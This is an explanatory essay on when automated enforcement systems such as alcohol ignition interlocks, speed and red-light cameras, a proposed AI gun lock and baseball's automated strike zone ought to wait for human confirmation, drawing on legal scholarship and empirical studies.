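# Human Oversight of Automated Enforcement: When a System Should Wait for a Person Before It Acts

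## What is automated enforcement, and where can a person stand in it?

In automated enforcement, a technical system responds to a person when its sensors or data indicate that the person has broken a rule or is about to break one. The response may be a warning, a fine, a locked door or a closed account. Speed cameras and ticket gates are familiar examples. A less familiar example, a car that will not start when its sensors indicate that the driver is drunk, raises most of the difficulties of automated enforcement.

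Such cars already exist in a limited form. American states order many people with drunk-driving convictions to fit an ignition interlock, a breathalyser that stops the engine from starting if the driver's reading is too high. Walford (2026), in *In-Car Breathalyzers Have Stopped 5.7 Million Drunk Driving Attempts*, reports a count by the campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving of more than 336,000 blocked starts in 2025 and more than 5.7 million since 2006.

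In 2021 Congress told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, to write a standard for all new passenger cars. According to NHTSA's report to Congress, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), the statute requires a car to detect that the driver may be impaired, or that the driver's blood alcohol has reached the legal limit, and then to "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation". Detection must be passive, which NHTSA interprets as requiring no direct action by the people inside. The standard was due in November 2024, but in February 2026 NHTSA still had none to offer because it knew of no production technology that could passively measure a driver's alcohol level at the legal limit. On 22 January 2026 the House voted 268 to 164 to keep the mandate, amid worries about false alarms and cars that won't move in an emergency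 (Hoodline, 2026).

### Surveillance, analysis, action

*Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) defines automated law enforcement as any computer-based system that takes input from unattended sensors, uses an algorithm to determine that someone has committed or is about to commit a crime, and then takes some responsive action. Because the definition includes crimes about to be committed, it covers systems that act in advance, such as one that stops a car from starting. The action need not be a punishment, so a system that only warns the person or only informs the police also qualifies.

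They divide the process into three stages. Surveillance covers everything that detects a possible crime. Analysis identifies the suspect and decides guilt and sentence. Action carries out the sentence. A red-light camera, for example, fires when a vehicle enters the junction on red, though many systems first allow a grace period of one or two tenths of a second. It photographs the vehicle entering the junction and again inside it, and records the date, time and speed. Software then reads the number plate and looks up the registered owner's address, and a machine prints and mails a ticket. The trigger, which is the system's finding that the conditions for an enforcement action are met, comes somewhere in the second stage.

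Two details of that sequence recur in almost every system of this kind. The first is the grace period. The traffic code forbids entering on red, but the software counts a violation only if the car enters more than a fraction of a second after the light turns red. A system's built-in norm is the rule as coded, which may differ from the law or moral rule it stands for. The gap is larger in the drink-driving mandate. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024), an earlier notice asking for public comment, distinguishes drunk driving, which means driving at or above the legal alcohol threshold, from alcohol-impaired driving, which can begin at lower concentrations. The statute allows a car to be built around either standard, though the first lets some impaired drivers go and the second stops some drivers who are within the legal limit.

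The camera recorded a car, but the ticket goes to the car's owner, who may not have been driving. Treating the owner as the driver is an example of context estimation, which means inferring facts that the system does not measure directly. Identity is one such fact. Intention, consent and emergency are others, and they are usually harder to infer.

Not every system automates all three stages. A police speed gun automates one measurement and leaves the rest to the officer. Hartzog and colleagues describe the K5, a 300-pound robot that patrols shopping malls and company campuses. It can scan 1,500 number plates a minute, but it is meant to alert the police, who then decide what to do.

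Private parties also use automated enforcement, and the K5 is one example, a private machine on private ground. Platforms suspend accounts for breaches of their terms of service, and an employer's software may cut a courier off from further shifts. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computation, uses the term "code-driven law" for norms written into computer code, and counts contracting parties, police and public administrations among those who may write them. Hicks (2022), in *Transparency, Compliance, And Contestability When Code Is(n't) Law*, notes that a private business can both make and enforce the rules within the system it runs, although state regulation may bind it and disputes can end up in court. Unlike with a traffic fine, one firm may write the rule, hold the evidence, impose the penalty and hear the complaint.

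### Prevention and sanction

An automated system can enforce a rule by making violations impossible or by letting them happen and then reacting. A railway, in an example from King's *Governing Governance* (2016), can build a barrier that keeps people without tickets off the platform, or it can let everyone board and fine those who have not paid. Computer scientists who study normative multi-agent systems, in which independent programs ("agents") deal with one another under rules ("norms"), have names for these two approaches. *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena* (Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum, 2007) calls the first regimentation and reserves "enforcement" for the second. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) calls them regimented and regulated enforcement. Since "enforcement" ordinarily covers both, "prevention" and "sanction" are clearer terms.

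Grossi and colleagues use chess to show how much the choice of enforcement matters, even when the rules stay the same. In electronic chess, a player cannot move a rook like a bishop because the program doesn't offer that move. At a real board with a referee who never misses a violation, players can make illegal moves, and might do so on purpose to distract the opponent or signal something. If the referee is human, some violations will go unseen, so players who keep to the rules earn some credit for it, and trust begins to matter.

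Prevention removes the chance to disobey and answer for it afterwards. To the agent, as Grossi and colleagues put it, a regimented norm "is just a fact". Hicks compares a speed limit with a password. A driver can exceed the limit and face a penalty, whereas a user with the wrong password stays logged out, and there is no misdeed to judge. This is harmless for passwords, but less so where the law recognises good reasons for breaking a rule. Hartzog and colleagues point out that many crimes allow a defence of necessity, such as speeding to get someone to a hospital. If speeding is only punished afterwards, the driver can get the patient there and a court can decide later whether the emergency was real. If the car cannot exceed the limit, there is no offence and so no hearing at which to plead necessity, and the patient has already suffered from the delay. King objects more generally that regimentation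 ignores the exceptional circumstances in which people should not follow a norm.

Prevention also has practical limits. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) observes that regimenting every action is often difficult or impossible, and Grossi and colleagues give tax as an example where an institution can only check and react. Prevention can also inconvenience everyone who would have complied anyway. A postal service could rule out damaged deliveries by making the courier wait while the addressee opens each parcel, but this would make the post much slower.

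A lock also needs a safe resting state. If a car detects alcohol before it moves, NHTSA thinks keeping it still is likely to be effective, but stopping it in the middle of a lane once it is moving could do serious harm. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, similarly requires a certified fallback to take over when vetting software blocks a command from an AI agent running a building's heating or other equipment.

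### Four arrangements

Under **prior confirmation**, the action takes effect only after a person has approved it. A red-light camera works this way if an officer looks at the photographs before the ticket goes out. How much this step adds depends on how carefully the person reviews the case. Hartzog and colleagues imagine an otherwise fully automated camera system in which an official gives each case "only a cursory inspection". Reviewers are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. The idea of meaningful human involvement responds to these problems. It means review by someone with the authority, information and time to change the outcome, and the law has developed its own tests for it.

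Under **override**, the action takes effect at once, but a person can stop or undo it. For example, if a traveller's valid ticket will not scan, the ticket gate stays shut, and an attendant can open it.

**Later review** happens after the action has taken effect, usually because somebody has complained. For example, a platform suspends an account, the user appeals, and a moderator looks at the case. Preventive actions can be reviewed this way as well as sanctions. Ghoroghi argues that even a physical check that blocks commands should come with reasons, appeal and remedy, because the model behind it can be wrong.

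**Full automation** means the action takes effect with no human decision in the individual case. Examples include electronic chess and a login page that rejects a wrong password.

The arrangements can overlap, since a ticket that an officer has confirmed may still be appealed. But they differ sharply in what happens when nobody acts. Where an officer must confirm each ticket, no ticket goes out if the officer is ill or overworked. Under override or later review, the action stands until someone intervenes, so a suspended user who doesn't know how to appeal, or gives up, experiences full automation even if the platform's rules provide for human review. Hartzog and colleagues want a person to come in after whichever stage is automated. If surveillance is automated, someone would look at the flagged data. If analysis is automated, someone would check the decision, and if the action is automated,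 there would be a human appeals process.

How well an override works depends on whether an operator or the person under restraint holds it. An operator, such as a gate attendant or a remote call centre, has no stake in the journey and can refuse a bad excuse, but may be absent or slow and often knows only what the system displays. The person under restraint is on the spot and knows whether there is an emergency, but has a strong incentive to claim one even when there is none. A fire exit with an alarm is a sensible compromise because anyone can push it open, but anyone who does so without cause has to explain why. This kind of override turns prevention back into something close to a sanction, since the person can again disobey first and answer for it later.

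An override used by the person being restrained suits a fire exit better than an alcohol interlock, where alcohol has impaired the judgment of the person pressing the button. It suits the proposed AI gun lock even less, because that lock is meant to stop someone set on doing harm. For such devices, an operator's override is the more natural choice, if an operator can answer in time.

### Two ways to be wrong

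Hoodline reports two kinds of worry about the car. One is a false alarm, in which the car wrongly registers a sober driver as over the limit. The other is a refusal in an emergency, which may involve no factual mistake. If a driver who is over the limit needs to escape a wildfire, the sensor reading is correct but the rule is wrong for the case.

Hartzog and colleagues give examples of both. In two of them, a car acts on false information. A robotic car slides through a stop sign on snow but records a proper stop because its wheels had stopped turning. Another crawls along a motorway at 15 miles an hour because a repair crew forgot to take down an electronic construction-zone sign. They also borrow a case from the philosopher Patrick Lin in which the car's sensors detect everything correctly. A small branch pokes into the road, and the oncoming lane is empty. A human driver would drift around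 the branch, but an automated car that obeys the ban on crossing a double yellow line stops dead, and the car behind hits it.

An automated system can get the facts wrong by triggering when there was no breach (a false positive) or by missing a real breach (a false negative). The number of false positives depends partly on the base rate, the share of observed cases that are real breaches. The base rate for drink-driving is low. NHTSA cites estimates of 227 billion car trips a year in the United States and 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving, or roughly one in 1,800 trips. It warns that even 99.9 percent accuracy could mean millions to tens of millions of wrong decisions a year. If the 0.1 percent error rate applies to every trip, the figure is higher, at about 227 million.

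Better sensors reduce mistakes about the facts, but they do not help when a rule does not suit the situation. The traditional remedy is discretion, an official's power not to enforce a rule, or to enforce it more mildly, in a particular case. Perfect enforcement, which catches or prevents every breach of the rule as written, allows no discretion. This is one reason Hartzog and colleagues want to keep some inefficiency in the process.

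A designer can instead write the exception into the rule. Yan and colleagues give an example in a programming language for norms, in which an agent called Alice is fined if she fails to complete a task within three seconds, unless she is in an emergency. In their worked run, the system fines Alice because it has no record of an emergency, though there could still be one. The rule now covers emergencies, but the system still has to establish whether one exists, which is difficult because somebody or something must tell it.

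A human reviewer therefore needs independent evidence to catch mistakes of fact. An officer who sees only the camera's two photographs, for example, may be unable to tell who was driving. The reviewer also needs permission to depart from the rule when applying it would be a mistake. An officer ordered to approve every clear photograph cannot excuse a driver who crossed on red to let an ambulance through.

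## What is the case for letting the system act alone?

Waiting for a person takes time and money, and the person may be prejudiced. A machine that acts alone can stop a harm before a person could respond. It can also treat similar cases the same way and cheaply catch far more breaches than a police patrol could. Defenders of full automation rely on all four advantages, but not every machine has all of them. Speed matters a great deal for a lock, which works even on people whom no penalty would deter. It hardly matters for a fine that arrives by post, which relies on deterrence.

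### Acting in time

Rich (2013), in *Should We Make Crime Impossible?*, applies the argument from speed to a lock that stops a car from starting when it detects too much alcohol in the driver's blood. American constitutional law treats a driving licence as a kind of property, so the state must give its holder a fair procedure before taking it away. But a hearing would have to take place between the sensor reading and the journey. Rich concludes that requiring one would make the lock useless, and that courts would probably not insist on it.

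There is even less time to wait for a person when guns are involved. In *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) imagine how the shooting at a Walmart in El Paso, Texas, might have gone if an AI had controlled the rifle. The system has records showing that the rifle is in the gunman's car, and where and for what purposes he may use it. When he tries to use it in the car park, the system rules out self-defence and locks the gun. If he carries on with a knife, the police may shoot him, and the AI controlling their guns lets them.

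To separate the attacker's shot from the officer's, they use the doctrine of double effect, a traditional principle about acts that have both good and bad effects. Philosophers have long used it to justify self-defence and just war. In this version, an action is permissible if it meets all of these conditions:

1. The action is not forbidden in itself, according to a ranking of actions that the system already has.
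2. Its net benefit exceeds some positive amount, γ.
3. The agent intends the good effects and none of the bad ones.
4. The bad effects are not the means of obtaining the good ones.
5. If there are bad effects, the agent would rather the situation were different and the action unnecessary.

Bringsjord and colleagues put the cases into a formal logic with symbols for what an agent knows, desires, intends and ought to do. They ran ShadowProver, a program that searches for proofs, on two simulations. The first, about the attacker, starts from the principle that nobody may act in a way that deprives an innocent person of the ability to pursue any goals. ShadowProver derived the prohibition and found no proof that double effect overrides it, so the gun must lock. This took less than a second on an Apple laptop. In the second simulation, a shot would kill the attacker and save four police officers,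 and ShadowProver took three seconds to prove that the gun must not lock.

In the simulations, a computer given a description of a simple case reaches a moral verdict fairly quickly, though three seconds is a long time for an officer under attack. This doesn't show that a computer could produce the description itself. Bringsjord and colleagues say that a guarding AI must be able to establish, for any person at any moment, whether the person intends something that involves using the weapon and whether that use is forbidden. In the simulations, the programmers supply the moral theory and the facts about intention, so no sensor has to work out why a man is raising a rifle. Even the formal definition of "preventing" someone from reaching a goal assumes that the system already knows what that person wants and plans to do.

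The moral conditions need human input too. Someone has to choose γ and classify the attacker's death as a side effect of saving the officers. The death could just as well be called the means of saving them, and then the shot would fail condition 4. Bringsjord and colleagues find condition 5 so hard to formalise that they leave it for later work.

The system is also biased towards locking the gun. Once ShadowProver has derived the prohibition, the system disables the gun unless ShadowProver can also prove an exception. A woman aiming at an intruder whom the sensors had missed would be unable to fire. Alice was in a similar position when Yan and colleagues' program fined her because it had no record of an emergency, but she could at least have appealed.

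The argument from speed is weaker than it looks, even in the El Paso story. By the time the man tries to shoot, the AI has already alerted the Texas Rangers, the state's investigative police. If there was time to alert them, there was probably time to ask one of them to confirm the lock. When there is no time to ask, speed is a reason to act first and have a person review the decision afterwards. Rich accepts this for cars, and wants them to keep a record so that a driver wrongly stopped by the lock can seek a remedy.

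Bringsjord and colleagues argue that an AI could already shut down a car if it detects that the would-be driver is above, say, 0.08 percent blood alcohol. This is a much easier case than the gun, because the offence depends on a measurement and the driver's intentions hardly matter. Elon University's *Michael Rich publishes op-ed in The New York Times* summarises a newspaper article in which Rich made a similar distinction. He thought perfect prevention might be good policy for strict-liability crimes, which require no guilty state of mind, but that for most other offences it was too great a threat to freedom of thought.

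### Stopping the wrong act and nothing else

An automated lock overrules someone even if it never makes a mistake, but Hooker and Kim (2019) argue in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* that this need not violate the person's autonomy. Following Kant, they hold that people act, as opposed to merely behaving, only if coherent reasons can explain what they do. To be coherent, the reasons must still make sense on the assumption that everyone with the same reasons does the same thing. Lying for convenience fails this test because nobody would believe the lies if everybody told them. Theft normally fails it too. On this view, a thief is normally not exercising autonomy, so a robot that grabs the thief's arm does not violate it.

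This covers coercion only when it prevents unethical behaviour and nothing else. Hooker and Kim contrast the grabbed arm with a robot that locks its owner in a closet to stop him falsifying his tax return. The closet also stops him doing many things he has every right to do. Hooker calls this the problem of "overkill" in an earlier solo draft with the same title (Hooker, 2018). The draft allows some overkill where the wrongdoer has implicitly consented to it. For instance, a householder may tie up a burglar if it would be irrational to doubt that the burglar would do the same with the roles reversed.

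A gun lock that blocks one murderous shot does well by this standard, as does an interlock that keeps a drunk person from driving but not from calling a taxi. Suspending a courier's account over one disputed delivery does badly because it also blocks all the honest deliveries. The proposal by Bringsjord and colleagues becomes overkill when they extend it to criminals whose guns have no AI in them, such as the smuggled rifles used in the attack on the Paris magazine *Charlie Hebdo*. They reply that AI elsewhere in a city full of sensors could have stopped the attackers on the way. But stopping a journey prevents much more than a shooting, and the sensors would have to monitor everyone else to find the two attackers.

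One can also reject Hooker and Kim's premise that a person who behaves unethically is not really acting. People often commit crimes for reasons that are easy to follow, and it is odd to say this of someone who has planned a robbery for months. Even if the premise is accepted, the argument defends a lock only when it correctly stops someone. A sober driver stuck in a car park because of a faulty sensor had an ethical plan, and the designer can expect there to be such drivers without knowing who they will be. Hooker's draft deals with a similar case, a bomb thrown into a crowd, by adding a principle of joint autonomy, so that not knowing which person the bomb will hurt is no excuse.

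### Making drunk driving impossible

Rich, a law professor, uses the term "impossibility structures" for government measures that make a crime practically impossible for everyone. A car that brakes by itself at every red light would be one, but a red-light camera is not, because it only leads to a sanction. The interlocks that courts order for convicted drunk drivers don't count, because a court has already found grounds to restrict the driver. An interlock in every new car would restrict drivers without such a finding, so it needs a different justification.

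Rich's case for letting the system act alone rests mainly on the harm drunk driving causes. Crashes involving drunk drivers killed more than 10,000 people in the United States in 2009. An ignition lock would also spare would-be offenders an arrest, a conviction and perhaps the loss of a job. Nobody has a legal right to drive drunk, and because a lock is not a punishment, Rich tolerates errors that would be unacceptable in a criminal court. The article recommends setting the cut-off slightly below the legal limit, so that measurement errors mostly affect people who have been drinking. Rich admits that this reverses Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to suffer. Rich is less tolerant of malfunctions that strand someone with no alcohol in their blood, since that person may be trying to get to work or to a doctor.

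Rich finds emergencies harder. Suppose a man who is over the limit is the only person who can drive his wife to hospital to give birth. An override that starts the car and alerts the police would help him. But Rich expects drunk drivers to overuse it, and a sober driver who used it would have to wait while the police checked. A lock with no override might also persuade an expectant father to stay sober. Rich calls these arguments inconclusive, which seems right because nobody knows how often either situation would arise.

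Making a crime impossible also eliminates trials for it, a loss that crash counts don't measure. At trials, people learn what the law condemns and sometimes persuade a court that the law is wrong. Virginia's ban on interracial marriage fell because Mildred and Richard Loving could challenge their convictions. Rich doubts that losing trials matters much for drunk driving, where few people think the prohibition itself unjust. It would matter more for a general policy of making crimes impossible.

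### What interlocks have achieved

Rich was writing about a passive sensor that is still not on the market, so the best evidence comes from breath-testing interlocks. Thirty-four states and Washington, DC, require them for all drunk-driving offenders, according to eDriving's *Ignition interlocks prevent more than 5.7 million attempts by alcohol-impaired drivers*. Interlocks are a fair test of full automation because no person takes part in the decision to keep the engine from starting.

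Alcohol ignition interlocks reduce violations while they are in the car, but the benefit disappears when they are removed. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, puts the effect at 36 violations among drivers with interlocks for every 100 among drivers without them. *Alcohol ignition interlock programmes for reducing drink driving recidivism*, a 2004 Cochrane review by Willis and colleagues, reached much the same conclusion but called for more randomised trials to rule out selection bias. That bias is a serious concern because the median programme enrolled only 13 percent of offenders, according to the Community Guide's *Motor Vehicle Injury Alcohol-Impaired Driving*, and those who agree to an interlock may be the ones readiest to change. WSIPP, Washington State's public policy institute, pooled four results covering 3,363 people with interlocks. Its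 adjustments cut the estimated effect from 0.467 to 0.265 on a standardised scale, which still represents a clear reduction in alcohol-related offences.

It is less certain whether interlocks prevent crashes. *Motor Vehicle Safety* (2025), a review of vehicle technology and legislation, cites two comparisons of American states. Kaufman and colleagues associated mandatory interlocks after every conviction with 15 percent fewer alcohol-related deaths for 2004 to 2013. For 2001 to 2019, Teoh and colleagues found that states with such laws had 26 percent fewer drivers with blood alcohol above 0.08 percent in fatal crashes than states with none. AAA (2026), a motoring organisation that campaigns for these laws, estimates that extending them to the remaining states would save 716 lives a year.

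However, *Effects of interventions for preventing road traffic crashes*, a 2022 overview of systematic reviews, lists interlocks as producing no reduction in alcohol-related crashes. It relies on a review that searched for studies only up to 2007. The College of Policing counts three crash studies and treats them as limited evidence that interlocks reduce crashes. The state comparisons are more recent and cover far more driving, so they probably deserve more weight, although a state that passes a strict interlock law may also be getting tougher on drunk driving in other ways.

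Rich hoped that making a crime impossible might start a "virtuous spiral", in which people come to see the crime as something one simply doesn't do. The relapse among convicted offenders after their locks are removed counts against this, at least for that group. It matters less for a permanent lock in every car. But such a lock would mostly test drivers who were never going to offend, and they may experience it quite differently.

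### Equal treatment

Police officers cannot stop everyone who breaks a traffic law, so they choose whom to stop, and prosecutors and judges make further choices later. Rich points out that race, gender, politics or personal dislike can influence any of these decisions. Police can put sobriety checkpoints in poor or minority neighbourhoods, and a checkpoint delays about a hundred drivers for each arrest. A lock in every car removes both the choice of whom to stop and the stop itself, which intrudes on innocent drivers even when the officer is fair.

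Cameras only partly share this advantage, because someone decides where they go. Rich concedes that technology for detecting crimes can be discriminatory if it covers only certain areas, and argues that a universal lock avoids the problem. SSTI's *Speed cameras lower speeds and prevent crashes, new research confirms* (2024) also warns that automated enforcement may fall disproportionately on disadvantaged communities. In *Use Speed Cameras to Change Drivers' Behavior* (2022), Muennig, a professor of health policy, complains that New York's cameras do not identify the driver, so the owner gets a small fine and no points on the licence. That penalty matters less to wealthier people, who can collect violations without worrying much. Muennig suggests telling their insurers about the violations.

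Automated traffic enforcement replaces many small decisions at the roadside with a few large ones about sites, thresholds and fines. These can be just as biased, but they are easier to check. Anyone can compare a list of camera sites with a map of crashes, whereas officers usually don't record why they stopped one car and not the next.

### The certainty of a ticket

A small penalty that nearly always follows may deter people better than a harsh one that rarely does. *Can speed cameras make streets safer?* (Stagoff-Belfort, Ben-Menachem and Beck, 2025) is the best recent test. It studied the 2,000 speed cameras that New York City introduced between 2014 and 2023. Because the city installed them in stages, the study could compare the change in places that had just received a camera with the change elsewhere over the same period. This method, known as difference-in-differences, helps separate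 the cameras' effect from city-wide trends. Collisions fell by an average of 5 percent a month and injuries by 2.5 percent. Over the first seven months, that amounted to 30 percent fewer collisions and 16 percent fewer injuries.

Violations spiked when a camera came on and were 47.7 percent below the baseline by the fifth month, according to the study, as quoted in Streetsblog New York City's *Thursday's Headlines*. This is the pattern one would expect if drivers were learning. Rutgers-Newark School of Criminal Justice's *Automated Speed Cameras Improved Road Safety in NYC* mentions two limits: the data include only collisions reported to the police, and New York confines its cameras to school zones.

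Other studies also found reductions, but of different sizes. The US Department of Transportation's *Deployment of Fixed Speed Cameras in New York City Reduced Traffic Crashes* (2025) summarises a separate study of the programme's expansion from 2019 to 2021, which found a 14 percent drop. On Roosevelt Boulevard in Philadelphia, SSTI reports, speeding violations fell by more than 90 percent, and researchers estimate that the cameras prevented 15 to 20 crashes a month. The College of Policing's *Speed cameras* draws on a review of 51 studies, in which sites with cameras had 19 percent fewer collisions and 21 percent fewer severe or fatal ones than sites without.

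The newest systematic review, *Effectiveness of speed cameras in reducing speed* (Amancio, Cecy Gadda and colleagues, 2026), covers only speed. It includes 94 studies from a search that ended in December 2024. Most of these compare speeds with and without a camera, and the researchers caution that many other features of a road also affect how fast people drive. They also mention the "kangaroo jump", in which drivers brake for the camera and speed up once they are past it. These drivers are certain to get a ticket for speeding only over a short stretch of road, so the camera deters them only there.

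These studies compare roads that have cameras with roads that don't, rather than automatic tickets with tickets an officer checks before posting, so they don't directly show whether a person should approve each ticket. A driver who gets a ticket in the mail a week later can't tell whether an officer checked it, and has the same reason to slow down either way. Certainty of punishment is a good argument for automatic detection, and it is compatible with having a person confirm each ticket first, as long as there are enough people to do it.

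### Cost

There may not be enough people to check every case. The New York study drew on 18 million tickets. At one minute each, checking them would take 300,000 hours, or about 15 full-time employees over the ten years, which a large city could afford. If each check took ten minutes, to allow time to look into an owner's explanation, the city would need about 150 employees.

A lock saves more because there is no offence to process. American police made over 1.4 million drunk-driving arrests in 2010, and Rich puts the cost of keeping someone in prison at a little under $24,000 a year. However, some of the saving only moves costs from the government to drivers. Traditional interlocks can cost a driver over $1,000 a year, and if car buyers had to pay for universal ones, most of the money would come from people who never drive drunk. Rich thinks the government should pay instead. Police may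 also lose interest in an offence that machines seem to have dealt with. The most determined drivers, who would still get round the lock, would then run little risk of arrest.

Easy enforcement also changes which rules the public will tolerate. Rich observes that people may accept a law because they expect it not to be fully enforced. In the 1970s, federal regulators briefly required new cars to have an interlock that kept the engine from starting until the driver fastened the seat belt. The interlock needed no police or courts and would presumably have saved lives, but the public objected so strongly that Congress barred the regulators from requiring it.

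## Can the built-in rule be wrong even when the system works as designed?

An automated system can do the wrong thing to people even when its information is accurate, because an accurate reading leads to the right response only if the built-in rule is also right. This would be true even if a car's alcohol sensor never misread a driver, speed cameras were exact, and government records contained no mistakes.

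A built-in rule can be wrong because the code misstates the law, in which case the program needs correcting, or because the code follows a law that lacks an exception it should have. Suppose a woman who has drunk too much to drive runs to her car to escape an attacker, and an alcohol interlock stops the car from starting. If the local courts would accept a plea of necessity, the interlock has misapplied the law. If they would reject it, the interlock has applied the law correctly and the fault is in the law itself.

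Other laws are tolerable only because the police seldom enforce them. Few people would want a ticket every time they jaywalked across an empty street, and the legislators who banned jaywalking probably never imagined that anyone could issue so many. A law may also be unjust however gently officials apply it. Hartzog and colleagues quote Henry David Thoreau, who had slavery in mind when he urged people to break the law if it made them agents of injustice to others. Accurate enforcement makes an unjust law worse. Moral norms, including the ethical theory that designers choose for an AI gun lock, can have similar faults.

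### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule defines a breach in advance, such as driving above 55 miles an hour. A standard sets a general aim, such as driving at a reasonable speed for the conditions, and whoever decides the case judges how it applies. Rules are easy to apply and predict, but they fit some cases badly. A 55 mph limit prohibits driving at 57 on an empty road in sunshine but allows driving at 50 in thick fog. Under a standard, a court can treat both drivers sensibly, though neither can be quite sure beforehand what it will decide.

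This seems to suggest that machines should enforce rules and people should apply standards, but that division is hard to maintain in practice, because programmers tend to turn standards into rules, and because rules leave more open to interpretation than they seem to. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that Australian commentators support the division. They think that programmers can easily code only prescriptive rules, and that a person should decide wherever the law calls for judgement.

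Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, saw both happen. They gave fifteen teams an excerpt from the American bankruptcy code and asked each to build software that would advise people in debt. Nine teams had only computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an upper-level law student. The excerpt contains a standard, which lets a debtor escape a student loan if repaying it would cause "undue hardship".

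None of the nine computer science teams noticed that the phrase was ambiguous. Six passed it on to the user, two borrowed a definition from disability law, and one left hardship out altogether, so its software told every debtor that student loans could not be cancelled. The law students noticed the ambiguity, but five of their six teams resolved it by making the standard stricter. Many of them replaced a test that courts use, whether the debtor could keep up a "minimal standard of living", with the federal poverty line. A poverty line is easy to code but harsher than the law, because judges have cancelled the loans of people who were not in poverty. The sixth team told users with student loans to see a lawyer.

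The teams did no better on the rule-like part of the excerpt. It covers debts from fraud, family support and student loans, and since a person can have more than one of these, the software has to check each separately. Only two of the fifteen teams wrote software that did this, one with a law student and one without. Several teams thought the provision would forgive a debt incurred through fraud if the debtor enrolled in school. The participants were students working on a single task, so a professional team with a testing budget might do better. But the students didn't recognise their mistakes, and most were willing to offer their software to the public.

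A law can be clearly worded and still be ambiguous as a set of instructions. According to *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (Coppola, 2026), the provision of Italian electoral law that distributes seats among 27 constituencies has no obscure words, but it does not specify how the calculations for the different constituencies fit together. Coppola programmed three possible readings and ran them on the votes from the 2022 general election. The choice of reading and the order of the constituencies can change who is elected, even with no miscounted votes or bugs. Under the reading that takes the constituencies one after another, reversing their order replaces six deputies with six others. In the order that officials use for their tables, that reading elects four people whom the reading used in practice does not.

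### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, Gregory Conti and John Nelson tested the automated enforcement of speed limits, which ought to be the easiest laws to automate. They recorded a Toyota Prius's speed during an hour-long commute and compiled a second dataset of the speed limits along the way. Working separately, 52 computer science students at the American military academy at West Point then had two weeks to write software that would find the violations and issue mock tickets.

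One group had to implement the letter of the law, and another its intent, which left room to tolerate minor infractions. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), a third group worked from a detailed written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had both reviewed.

*Strict-ish liability?*, from Practical Ethics, describes programs that processed data from the same commuter's drive. Some issued no tickets, while others issued one for every sensor reading above the speed limit. At the highest count, the commuter would have received more than 500 tickets in an hour.

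Much of the difference came from what each program counted as one offence. Suppose the sensor takes a reading every second and the car spends a minute at three miles an hour over the limit. A program that treats each reading as an offence issues 60 tickets. A program that treats consecutive readings as a single offence issues one ticket, and a program that allows a margin of five miles an hour issues none. All three arguably enforce the same speed limit. Legislators had little reason to specify which method to use when a police officer with a speed gun took one reading and stopped the car.

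Programmers also have to choose how far over the limit a driver can go before the program penalizes them. On hilly stretches, the Prius exceeded the limit even with its cruise control set to it, so a program with no margin would punish drivers who make every reasonable effort to comply. Police officers generally allow for this without being told. When the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own software, all said no except one, who said yes if she could secretly exempt herself, according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013).

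The programmers were students without legal training, and a real traffic authority would be unlikely to let each programmer decide alone. Shay's team likewise warns against leaving such choices to outside contractors and wants someone with rule-making authority to make them, with the code open to inspection. At the same conference, the law professor Harry Surden pointed out that the popular American tax program TurboTax already contains many such judgments, which the tax authorities accept largely without question.

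A careful specification would remove most of the variation in the number of tickets, but it could still be wrong. *Le Nozze di Giustizia* (2024), a study of European traffic regulations, finds that some numerical laws imply absurd results when taken literally, and that some of these would have gone unnoticed even if the legislators had written the laws in code.

### Seven years to automate the strike zone

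Major League Baseball needed seven years to automate a single rule, even though it had advantages the West Point students lacked. The league writes its own rules, could afford twelve high-speed cameras per ballpark, and had time to work slowly. *Inside Baseball* (Wang, Kamino and colleagues, 2026) drew its findings from interviews with league executives and fans, visits to games and a review of documents.

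In baseball, when a batter doesn't swing at a pitch, an umpire decides whether the ball passed through the strike zone. If it did, the pitch is a strike, which counts against the batter. The rulebook defines the zone as a three-dimensional space above home plate. It reaches from just below the batter's kneecap to halfway between his shoulders and the top of his trousers, measured when he is in his stance and ready to swing.

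The league's Automated Ball-Strike System enforces a different zone, a flat plane over the middle of the plate that runs from 27 percent to 53.5 percent of the batter's standing height. The league had tried basing the zone on the batter's stance, but the tracking was not reliable enough, partly because it had no measuring point between the hip and the shoulder. The league chose the percentages after seeing how different settings affected play, because fans like to see more balls hit and fewer strikeouts.

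The flat plane grew out of players' complaints about curveballs. In 2019 the system enforced a three-dimensional zone, as the rulebook requires. Curveballs drop so steeply that they can clip a corner of that zone while looking like obvious misses. The rulebook counts these pitches as strikes, but umpires hardly ever call them that. Umpires told the league that nobody would believe the machine if it did, so the league changed the zone until the machine's calls matched theirs. The system had applied the rule as written, but people in the game were fairly sure the rule was wrong.

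The league also changed who makes the calls. At first, the system made every call and relayed it to the umpire through an earpiece. In the format chosen for the 2026 regular season, the umpire makes every call, but a team can challenge it, and the system's call is then final. A team may keep challenging until it has been wrong twice. In the highest minor league in 2024, teams made an average of 3.9 challenges a game under this format, about one pitch in a hundred. The challenge format reverses the usual idea of oversight, in which a machine acts first and a person reviews the result.

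In a league survey from 2024, 54 percent of players and coaches preferred challenges, 38 percent wanted human umpires to make every call and 8 percent wanted full automation. Among fans the figures were 47, 30 and 23 percent. Baseball is entertainment, though, and some of what people wanted to keep has no equivalent in law enforcement. Catchers, for example, take pride in "framing", or moving the glove to make a near miss look like a strike, which full automation would make useless. The survey therefore doesn't show that drivers would want to keep similar human errors in traffic enforcement.

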